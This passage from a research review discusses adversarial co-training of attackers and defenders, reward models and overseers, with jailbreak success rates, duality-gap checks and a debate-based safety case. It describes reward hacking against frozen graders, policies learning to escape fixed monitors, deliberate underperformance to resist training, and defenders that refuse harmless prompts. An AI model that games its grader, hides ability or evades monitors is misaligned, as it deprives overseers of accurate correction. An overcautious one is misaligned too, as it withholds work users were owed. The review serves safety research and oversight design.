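The benefit of averaging depends on the learning method, so it does not always fix unstable training between two models. AdvGame normally uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the better of two answers more likely and can learn from answers that a slightly different model wrote, whereas GRPO is meant to learn from the current model's own answers. When Paulus and colleagues added averaging to the GRPO version, its attack success rate rose from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak.

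None of these experiments isolates the effect of dropping the zero-sum payoff. The GRPO version of AdvGame comes closest, since it differs from Self-RedTeam mainly in its payoff and its separate weights. It did much better than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak but only slightly better on HarmBench and DAN, so most of AdvGame's advantage on those last two tests seems to come from other parts of the method.

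The defender was also safest against the kind of attack it had trained on. Two adaptive methods that write readable prompts succeeded against it 7.2% and 10.0% of the time, compared with 45.0% and 48.8% against the original model. A method that produces unreadable text, which AdvGame's attacker was never meant to cover, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam.

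A weak attacker can also make the defender overcautious. The Llama 3.1 8B defender answered only 69.9% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, down from 98.8% before training. The Qwen defender still answered 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the Llama attacker was too weak to write difficult harmless prompts, so the defender got too little practice in telling them from harmful ones.

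### Training the two sides in turn

Microsoft's *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) alternates updates between an attacker and a defender. The attacker trains for 10 steps while the defender is frozen, then they switch. Both learn with GRPO, and GPT-4.1 supplies the rewards.

Each of the defender's batches mixes harmful and harmless requests to stop it from refusing everything. On a harmful request, the defender's reward is 1 − A, where A measures how far its answer fulfils the request. On a harmless one, its reward is H, which measures how helpful the answer is. A defender that always refused would do well on the harmful requests but very badly on the harmless ones. H stayed high throughout training.

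Excessive refusal is a real risk. Paulus and colleagues tested LifelongSA, a 2025 method that trains an attacker and a defender in turn for two rounds. Its defender gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of disguised harmful requests but answered only 11.2% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks.

Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated each version of their training three times. The table gives the average attack success rate and the standard deviation between runs.

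| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching every 10 steps | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| Switching every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |
| Attacker without prior training | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |

The length of each turn made little difference compared with the variation between runs. Training the attacker beforehand seems to have mattered more. When both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones. Almost every attack then fails, so GRPO gets little training signal. The policy becomes too strong for the overseer, which is the reverse of the usual problem in GANs.

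A more capable attacker also produced a safer defender. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion one lowered attack success against the same 7-billion defender from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench, and from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak. But the defender answered fewer of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, 88.8% instead of 95.6%.

The variation between runs also calls for caution about AdvGame, which reports one figure per version. If its runs vary as much as these, chance could explain part of the 8-point gap between its trained and fixed attackers on WildJailbreak, but it is unlikely to explain the 41-point gap between averaging and no averaging.

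During alternating training, the attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, which Bullwinkel and colleagues think may explain why the defender remained weak on DAN. They tried two remedies that encourage variety in the attacker's wording, but its main strategy hardly changed. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly or adding jailbreaks from outside sources.

None of these studies compares simultaneous and alternating updates with the models, rewards and learning method held constant. The evidence for training the attacker at all is fairly good, but little evidence favours either schedule.

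### When the reward model stays frozen

In red-teaming, the classifier that rules on each answer usually stays frozen while the attacker changes. In ordinary reinforcement learning from a reward model, developers often freeze the entire overseer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the consequences in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score roughly followed

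R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting point, which measures how far the policy has moved, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is largest when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero when log d = α/β, so a policy that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best point loses all of its gain. Larger reward models trained on more data did better but did not remove the problem.

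A frozen reward model can fail even when it is given the correct answer. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on mathematics problems with a reward model that read each solution next to a reference answer. With the reward model frozen, the reward rose to nearly 1.0 while the policy got worse. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports that average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 54.9% to 38.9%, but the five post-training scores it lists average only about 29%, so the drop may have been larger. A Llama model's accuracy fell from 38.5% to 24.8%.

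The same thing can happen with any frozen overseer, and training against a fixed monitor can teach a policy to escape its notice.

### Where the new labels come from

Cooper avoids the collapse by updating the reward model at every step. For each problem, the policy writes 16 solutions, the reward model scores them, and the policy learns from the scores. A rule-based program then compares each final answer with the reference answer, and the training procedure picks one solution that passes. An assistant model rewrites that solution to reach a wrong answer, and the program confirms that the new version fails. The reward model learns to score the original above the rewritten version.

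In a test on 1,098 solutions, 96% of those the program accepted were correct, so its acceptances are good labels. Its rejections alone would be poor labels because it recognised only 63% of all the correct solutions. About 28% of the solutions it rejected were correct, and it often rejected these because they gave the answer in an unusual format. Cooper therefore creates wrong solutions on purpose.

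With these updates, the reward stayed around 0.5 and Qwen's average accuracy reached 58.0%. The wrong solutions are rewritten versions of the policy's correct ones, so the two probably share much of their style. If so, the reward model learns not to treat style as a sign of correctness, and the policy gains less by changing its style.

Hong and colleagues also tracked the reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark. It was 89.4% before policy training and stayed at about 89.7% during co-training. The frozen model the policy exploited was therefore almost as accurate on the benchmark as the updated model that resisted exploitation. A fixed benchmark tests the reward model on other models' solutions, not on the unusual ones a policy finds when searching for reward.

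Using the rule-based program directly as the reward gave an average accuracy of 57.5%, only half a point lower than Cooper's. Since Cooper also needs such a program for its labels, developers who can use Cooper may not need a learned reward model at all. Cooper also skips the reward model's update on any problem where no solution passes, so the reward model learns nothing from the problems the policy can't solve.

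In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) retrain the reward model without new outside labels. They first train the policy on pairs of answers that the reward model has ranked. They then assume that the updated policy's answers are better than the old policy's and train the reward model to prefer them. They discard a pair if the existing reward model strongly prefers the old answer.

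Retraining the reward model along with the policy could make a mistake grow, which is the joint drift that Barak warned about. If the reward model scores confident answers too highly, the policy becomes more confident, and the next round of labels marks its new answers as improvements. The reward model then learns to reward confidence even more. Discarding suspicious pairs doesn't help much, because the same flawed reward model does the filtering. Shi and colleagues also use it to choose which version of the policy to keep.

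No such drift appeared in their results. With GPT-4 as an outside judge, the policy's win rate on ordinary instructions, adjusted for answer length, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. A comparable method that didn't update the reward model reached 47.2%. But the experiment had only two rounds of policy training with one reward-model update between them. The starting reward model was also among the best of its size, so the assumption that new answers were better was probably true at first. That assumption should become less reliable as the policy runs out of real improvements and finds more of the reward model's errors.

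Developers could limit drift by adding a few trusted labels in every round. Even a small sample could show whether people still agree that the new answers are better, though it might miss rare faults. Developers would learn more from each label by choosing answers on which the old and new reward models disagree.

### Strengthening the reward model in advance

Developers can also train a reward model against attacks before the policy learns from it. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) get extra labels from the rule that an answer should not score higher after a program damages it or inserts irrelevant text. The rule needs no new human judgements, because it compares an answer only with an altered copy of itself. The reward model still learns from existing preference data which original answers are better.

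Policies trained with the strengthened reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and another language model chose their answers modestly more often. In one comparison, it chose the answer from the strengthened reward model's policy 46.1% of the time and the answer from the ordinary reward model's policy 39.9%, with the rest tied. Stronger adversarial training made the reward model slightly worse at predicting preferences on held-out data, but the resulting policy was about as good. As in Cooper, accuracy on held-out data poorly predicted how well the reward model would hold up when used to train a policy.

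The strengthened models were still far from secure. Tamber and colleagues searched for edits that would raise a rejected answer's score above the preferred one's. Against the strengthened models, the search succeeded 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of edit, compared with 93% to 99% against the ordinary reward model. It did need more steps against the strengthened models. Training against one type of edit often gave little protection against inserted text, and vice versa. The rule can't correct a reward model that overrates a fluent but wrong answer, because such an answer is not a damaged copy of anything.

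A more ambitious proposal is to train the grader against a model that searches for its mistakes. *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk Noam Brown gave on behalf of Stephen McAleer, describes a minimax game that does this. The proposal is McAleer's, and Brown said where he disagreed with it. A discriminator learns to tell reward hacking from honest work, while a generator learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator misclassifies. Developers use a great deal of computation on this game, then use the discriminator to grade the actual agent during training and to monitor it once it is in use.

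McAleer favors using so much computation because agents improve as developers put more of it into reinforcement learning, so oversight should improve with more computation too. A short round of safety training at the end might only teach the agent to behave well on tasks that look like safety training. McAleer also expects capable agents to outsmart small trusted monitors eventually. Brown is less sure, because checking work may be easier than doing it. The small verifiers in OpenAI's prover-verifier games give Brown's view some support.

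If developers freeze the grader before they train the agent, the grader can't adapt to exploits the agent finds, so the generator has to find them in advance. The grader will be robust only if the generator has searched at least as widely as the agent later will, which is hard to ensure if the agent is more capable or works on different tasks. Continuing to train the grader alongside the agent would help, because the grader could then learn from the agent's own attempts to exploit it.

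The proposal also needs ground truth to determine whether the generator has fooled the discriminator. Code with hidden tests and mathematics with known answers can provide it. Brown and McAleer acknowledge that a discriminator could become very robust on such tasks and still be unreliable on tasks without a ground truth. For example, a discriminator that has learned to spot code written only to pass its tests may not detect that a research summary omits inconvenient results. Developers could measure part of this risk by withholding whole categories of checkable tasks from the game, then having a new generator try to fool the discriminator on them.

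## How can developers tell whether the overseer is still ahead?

Developers can find out how good a finished overseer is by training a new opponent against it, but this takes a lot of compute. Every training run already produces the share of rounds each side wins, with no need to train a new opponent, but developers can tell little from it about whether the overseer is keeping up.

If the overseer wins 50% of rounds throughout training, the two models may have reached an equilibrium, or they may be chasing each other in a cycle. They may also be drifting together towards bad outputs that persuade the judge. In the game sin(x + y), for instance, the payoff stays constant when both models learn equally fast, even though both keep changing.

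Losses don't reliably show whether the overseer is ahead either. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues, 2020) compares the losses of a small GAN in three runs. In the run that converged, the discriminator's loss fell and the generator's rose before both levelled off. The losses behaved similarly in a run with mode collapse and in one that diverged, and the diverging run even had much lower average losses than the one that converged.

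### Matches between saved checkpoints

Developers can learn more by regularly saving checkpoints of both models and testing overseers against policies from other checkpoints. The table gives invented win rates for the overseer saved at checkpoint 4. In both cases, every overseer wins 50% of rounds against the policy from its own checkpoint, so the ordinary win rate is flat.

| Case | Against policy 1 | Against policy 2 | Against policy 3 | Against policy 4 |
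|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 98% | 94% | 80% | 50% |
| Cycle | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |

In the progress case, the overseer beats every older policy. In the cycle, it beats policy 3 just as often but loses to policy 1, because it can no longer catch that policy's faults. A developer who looked only at policies 3 and 4 could not tell the two cases apart.

Kenton and colleagues ran a test of this kind on debate training with a 100-word limit on critiques. They matched the generator and critic from each checkpoint against opponents from the same point in training and from 5% of the run earlier and later. Newer generators won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and newer critics won more often against a fixed generator until about 25%. After those points, neither side improved consistently. Accuracy on held-out problems also levelled off about 40%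 of the way through training, and they saw no clear cycling.

This is good evidence that rapid progress had stopped, but the test covered only a narrow window, so it could have missed a cycle. Suppose a cycle took 60% of the run to complete and moved win rates by up to 6 points. A critic would then win 53% of rounds against a generator from 5% of the run earlier, and that small an edge is easy to mistake for noise. It would win only 44% against a generator from 45% earlier, but the test included no such match. The test could also miss a cycle that took exactly 5% of the run, because every checkpoint would fall at the same stage of the cycle.

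A wider test would match every saved critic against every saved generator. With 20 checkpoints, this takes 400 pairings instead of 58, but no extra training. It would also show whether the final critic still catches mistakes the generator made early and later stopped making.

Even the full set of pairings tests each model only against opponents from the same training run. The same frozen judge also scores every match, so if the generator and critic both get better at swaying it, the results will look like progress.

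### Duality gap and exploitability

A stricter test compares each model with the strongest possible opponent. A model's exploitability is how much its opponent could gain by switching to a best response while the model stays fixed:

Exploitability of the policy = max over y′ of f(x, y′) − f(x, y)

Exploitability of the overseer = f(x, y) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)

Here x and y are the current models, and x′ and y′ range over all possible replacements. Adding the two gives the duality gap:

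DG(x, y) = max over y′ of f(x, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)

The duality gap is never negative, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In the confidence game f = xy, with x and y between −1 and 1, the gap equals |x| + |y|. If two models circle the equilibrium at a distance of 1, the payoff equals its equilibrium value of 0 four times per lap, but the gap never falls below 1.

For oversight, the two parts are worth reporting separately. The policy's exploitability equals the training gap, φ(x) − f(x, y), so it measures how far the overseer is from its best response. The overseer's exploitability measures how much the policy could gain if developers froze the overseer and kept training the policy.

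An overseer can be highly exploitable in this sense even when training has gone well. Take f = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2, again with both numbers between −1 and 1. At (0, 0), the overseer is at its best response, and no other policy would do better once the overseer responded to it. The duality gap is still 0.5, because the policy could gain that much if the overseer were frozen, so a developer who insisted on a gap of zero would reject this pair.

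*On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* proposes the proximal duality gap, which can track convergence in GANs that have no Nash equilibrium because it tests for a proximal equilibrium instead.

### Searching for a stronger opponent

Finding the exact maximum and minimum is intractable for neural networks, so developers have to search for strong opponents. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, did this by training each model further:

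1. Freeze the generator and train a copy of the discriminator against it for a fixed number of steps.
2. Freeze the original discriminator and train a copy of the generator against it.
3. Measure the payoff in both contests and subtract the generator copy's result from the discriminator copy's.

The copies start from the current parameters, which saves time. Grnarova and colleagues used separate data for the original training, the search and the final measurement, because a copy that had memorised its examples would otherwise seem stronger than it was.

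A limited search finds only some of the possible gain. If further training raises the overseer's win rate by 3 points, a better search might have raised it by 20. Sampling error aside, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the frozen model's exploitability, so a large gain proves that the model has a weakness. But the gain may be small only because the search was poor.

On small artificial datasets, the estimates clearly separated good runs from bad ones. A GAN that learned all eight clusters in a ring had a final gap of 0.04, while an unstable one that covered only two had a gap of 13. Another GAN, which ended up producing only a single handwritten digit, had a gap that was flat but not zero, so developers need to check the gap's size as well as its trend. Longer searches raised the estimate for one failed run from 10.8 after 500 steps to 13.7 after 2,000, but did not change the ranking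 of the runs.

The combined gap was less informative when the discriminator had no regularisation. For one such GAN, trained on small photographs, the gap's correlation with FID was only 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the generator's payoff against the strongest discriminator found. Grnarova and colleagues suspect that the generator was improving while the discriminator got worse, which the combined gap would obscure.

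Sidheekh and colleagues later found that the search can fail. If training has stopped where both gradients are zero, a gradient search starting there has no direction to follow. In the game x² + 2xy + y²/2, where the overseer can get stuck at its worst reply, a search from y = 0 never moves, but one from y = 0.01 moves steadily away and raises the payoff.

In experiments by Sidheekh and colleagues, the standard estimate fell almost to zero for collapsed and diverging GANs as well as for good ones. When they made a small random change to each copy before the search, the estimates for failed runs stayed above zero. They also trained a small controller network to decide when to update each model, rewarding it for a low gap. After training on one artificial dataset, the controller did better than the usual schedule of five discriminator steps per generator step on another artificial dataset and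 on handwritten digits. An oversight team could use the measured gap to decide when the overseer needs extra training.

These searches took little compute because the networks were small. With language models, each search is another reinforcement learning run. Picking the strongest opponent from saved checkpoints, much as cross-play does, takes less compute. Grnarova and colleagues also tried this, and it generally worked better with a mixture of earlier and later checkpoints than with earlier ones alone.

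Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a frozen generator doesn't show how much their debate-trained critic could still have improved, because they rewarded the critic for correct verdicts rather than for winning and used a generator that had not been trained through debate.

### The equilibrium claim in a safety case

How small the gap needs to be depends on what developers want to conclude from it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, rest a whole safety argument on it. In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate and continues the training while the agent is in use. The case makes four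 main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

To support claim 1, the company would have to show that a suitable pair of models exists, that training has converged to a local equilibrium, and that this equilibrium is also approximately global. An equilibrium is approximately global if neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy, however different.

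A mathematical proof could establish that the models exist. As evidence of convergence, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look reasonable. They offer much less evidence for the step from local to global. They note that algorithms can quickly solve simple leader-follower games whose strategies fit in a table, but acknowledge that debate between neural networks is not such a game. The hardness results for minimax problems give further reason for doubt. Buhl and colleagues think the most likely failure is that a model deliberately avoids its best play, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank.

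Diminishing returns are weak evidence even for a local equilibrium, because reward can also stop rising when the models cycle or when one overpowers the other. Low exploitability after several strong searches would be better evidence. It means the searches found little that either model could gain by changing while the other stays fixed. Some of the searches should start from very different models, since large changes have to be ruled out as well as small ones.

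Developers also need to define "approximate" numerically. In prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 and three levels, the theory guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of only 1/256, so gains of that size matter. If payoffs varied as much as win-or-lose results do, developers would need about 65,000 debates to measure an average payoff with a standard error of 1/512, half the guaranteed payoff.

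A related objection, from a commenter on UK AISI's forum version of the safety case, is that the debaters' skill (measured by Elo, for example) may keep rising with further training, so developers need to know how much skill is enough. A proof of claim 2 could answer this by showing how the error rate depends on the remaining gap.

### When a model withholds its best play

A model could also keep its reward flat on purpose. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes exploration hacking, in which an AI gives the best actions such a low probability that training never samples them and so never reinforces them. In a debate, a critic might know an argument that would expose a wrong answer but never make it. The judge would then accept the answer, and both players' rewards would look settled.

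Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested whether language models can resist reinforcement learning in this way. They trained models to underperform on certain tasks, sometimes only in particular contexts, and then tried to restore performance with reinforcement learning. The most resistant models hardly improved, although the same methods worked on models without the initial training. On a reward curve, a resistant model looks as if it has reached its limit. A model that withheld only its best strategies would be harder to notice, because its reward would rise normally before levelling off.

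Other methods did expose these models. A separate monitor that read their outputs could tell them apart from models that were merely weak. Adding random noise to the weights lowered their ordinary performance but temporarily raised the performance they had been suppressing. Supervised training on good examples restored the hidden ability within about 100 steps, because this training doesn't depend on the model trying the right actions.

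These models were relatively easy to catch because they reasoned openly about underperforming. Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models, which were not trained to underperform, sometimes reason about holding back when they know enough about their training. These models were more able to reason about such a plan than inclined to carry it out. In *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, Redwood Research expects deliberate underperformance to be easy to train away in some domains and nearly impossible in others.

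UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* suggests a test similar to searching for a duality gap. Developers hold one player constant and train the other further. If the constant player's reward does not fall significantly, this is evidence that it was not withholding better play. UK AISI's alignment agenda lists whether the test works in practice as an open problem.

The test could give false reassurance if the player in training is the one holding back, because it may keep avoiding its best arguments during the test and leave the constant player's reward unchanged. This is a particular concern in self-play debate, where both players are the same model. It would be safer to train a different model as the challenger, or to first give the challenger supervised training on strong critiques. A fall in the constant player's reward is also ambiguous, since the challenger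 may have learned to mislead the judge instead of finding real faults.

UK AISI also proposes sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate what the trained model could have found. If a trusted model writes a decisive critique 2% of the time, a batch of 50 attempts will include at least one about 64% of the time. If the trained critic wins less often than the best of these attempts, it is missing reward it could probably have earned. But the method can't reveal arguments the trusted model couldn't produce. In its forum post, UK AISI says it strongly expects developers to need new techniques for examining models' internals.

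### Evidence from outside the game

Low exploitability guarantees good outputs only if the payoff rewards them. Grnarova and colleagues proved that, with unlimited networks, a GAN's duality gap, which measures exploitability, is at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated data. A gap of zero therefore means that the generated data match the real distribution exactly. This guarantee holds because the payoff is calculated using real data. When the payoff is a judge's verdict, a gap of zero means only that neither model can win more verdicts by changing its own strategy.

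Developers therefore need some tasks with trusted answers that they keep out of training, as Kenton and colleagues did with their mathematics problems. In other domains, developers can plant faults or pay experts to audit a random sample. If experts find no faults in 300 outputs that the overseer approved, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of approved outputs contain faults the experts would recognise.

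Results on checkable tasks may not carry over to other tasks. UK AISI warns that alignment methods may work unusually well on tasks people can easily oversee, so testing on those tasks may not reveal how the methods fail. One of its proposals is sandwiching, in which a person works with a model and tries to match someone with more expertise. The expert provides a standard that the person and the model lack.

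Newly trained opponents can find weaknesses that models trained together no longer test. For example, developers could train a new overseer from a different base model on the policy's latest outputs and see whether it catches faults that the current overseer misses. They could also train a new policy to attack the current overseer. UK AISI suggests a stricter version in which a red team trains bad behaviour into a model using any method it chooses. The developers then apply their oversight method without knowing what the red team did, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

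Without ground truth, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, but exploitability estimates can still help them decide when to stop training. In one of Grnarova and colleagues' experiments, the duality gap fell and stayed low until about 40,000 steps, then rose as the generator collapsed, so a developer watching the gap could have stopped in time.

For language models, developers could set the search effort and the largest acceptable gain before training begins. At each checkpoint, they would freeze the policy and train both the current overseer and a fresh one against it. They would then repeat this search with two and four times as many steps. Gains of 2, 2.2 and 2.3 points would suggest that longer searches of this kind would find little more, whereas gains of 2, 4 and 8 would suggest that the search was far too short. A gain above the limit would mean the overseer needs more training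 before the policy's next update. If the gains stay below the limit at several checkpoints and the latest overseer still beats the old policies, the developers could reasonably stop.
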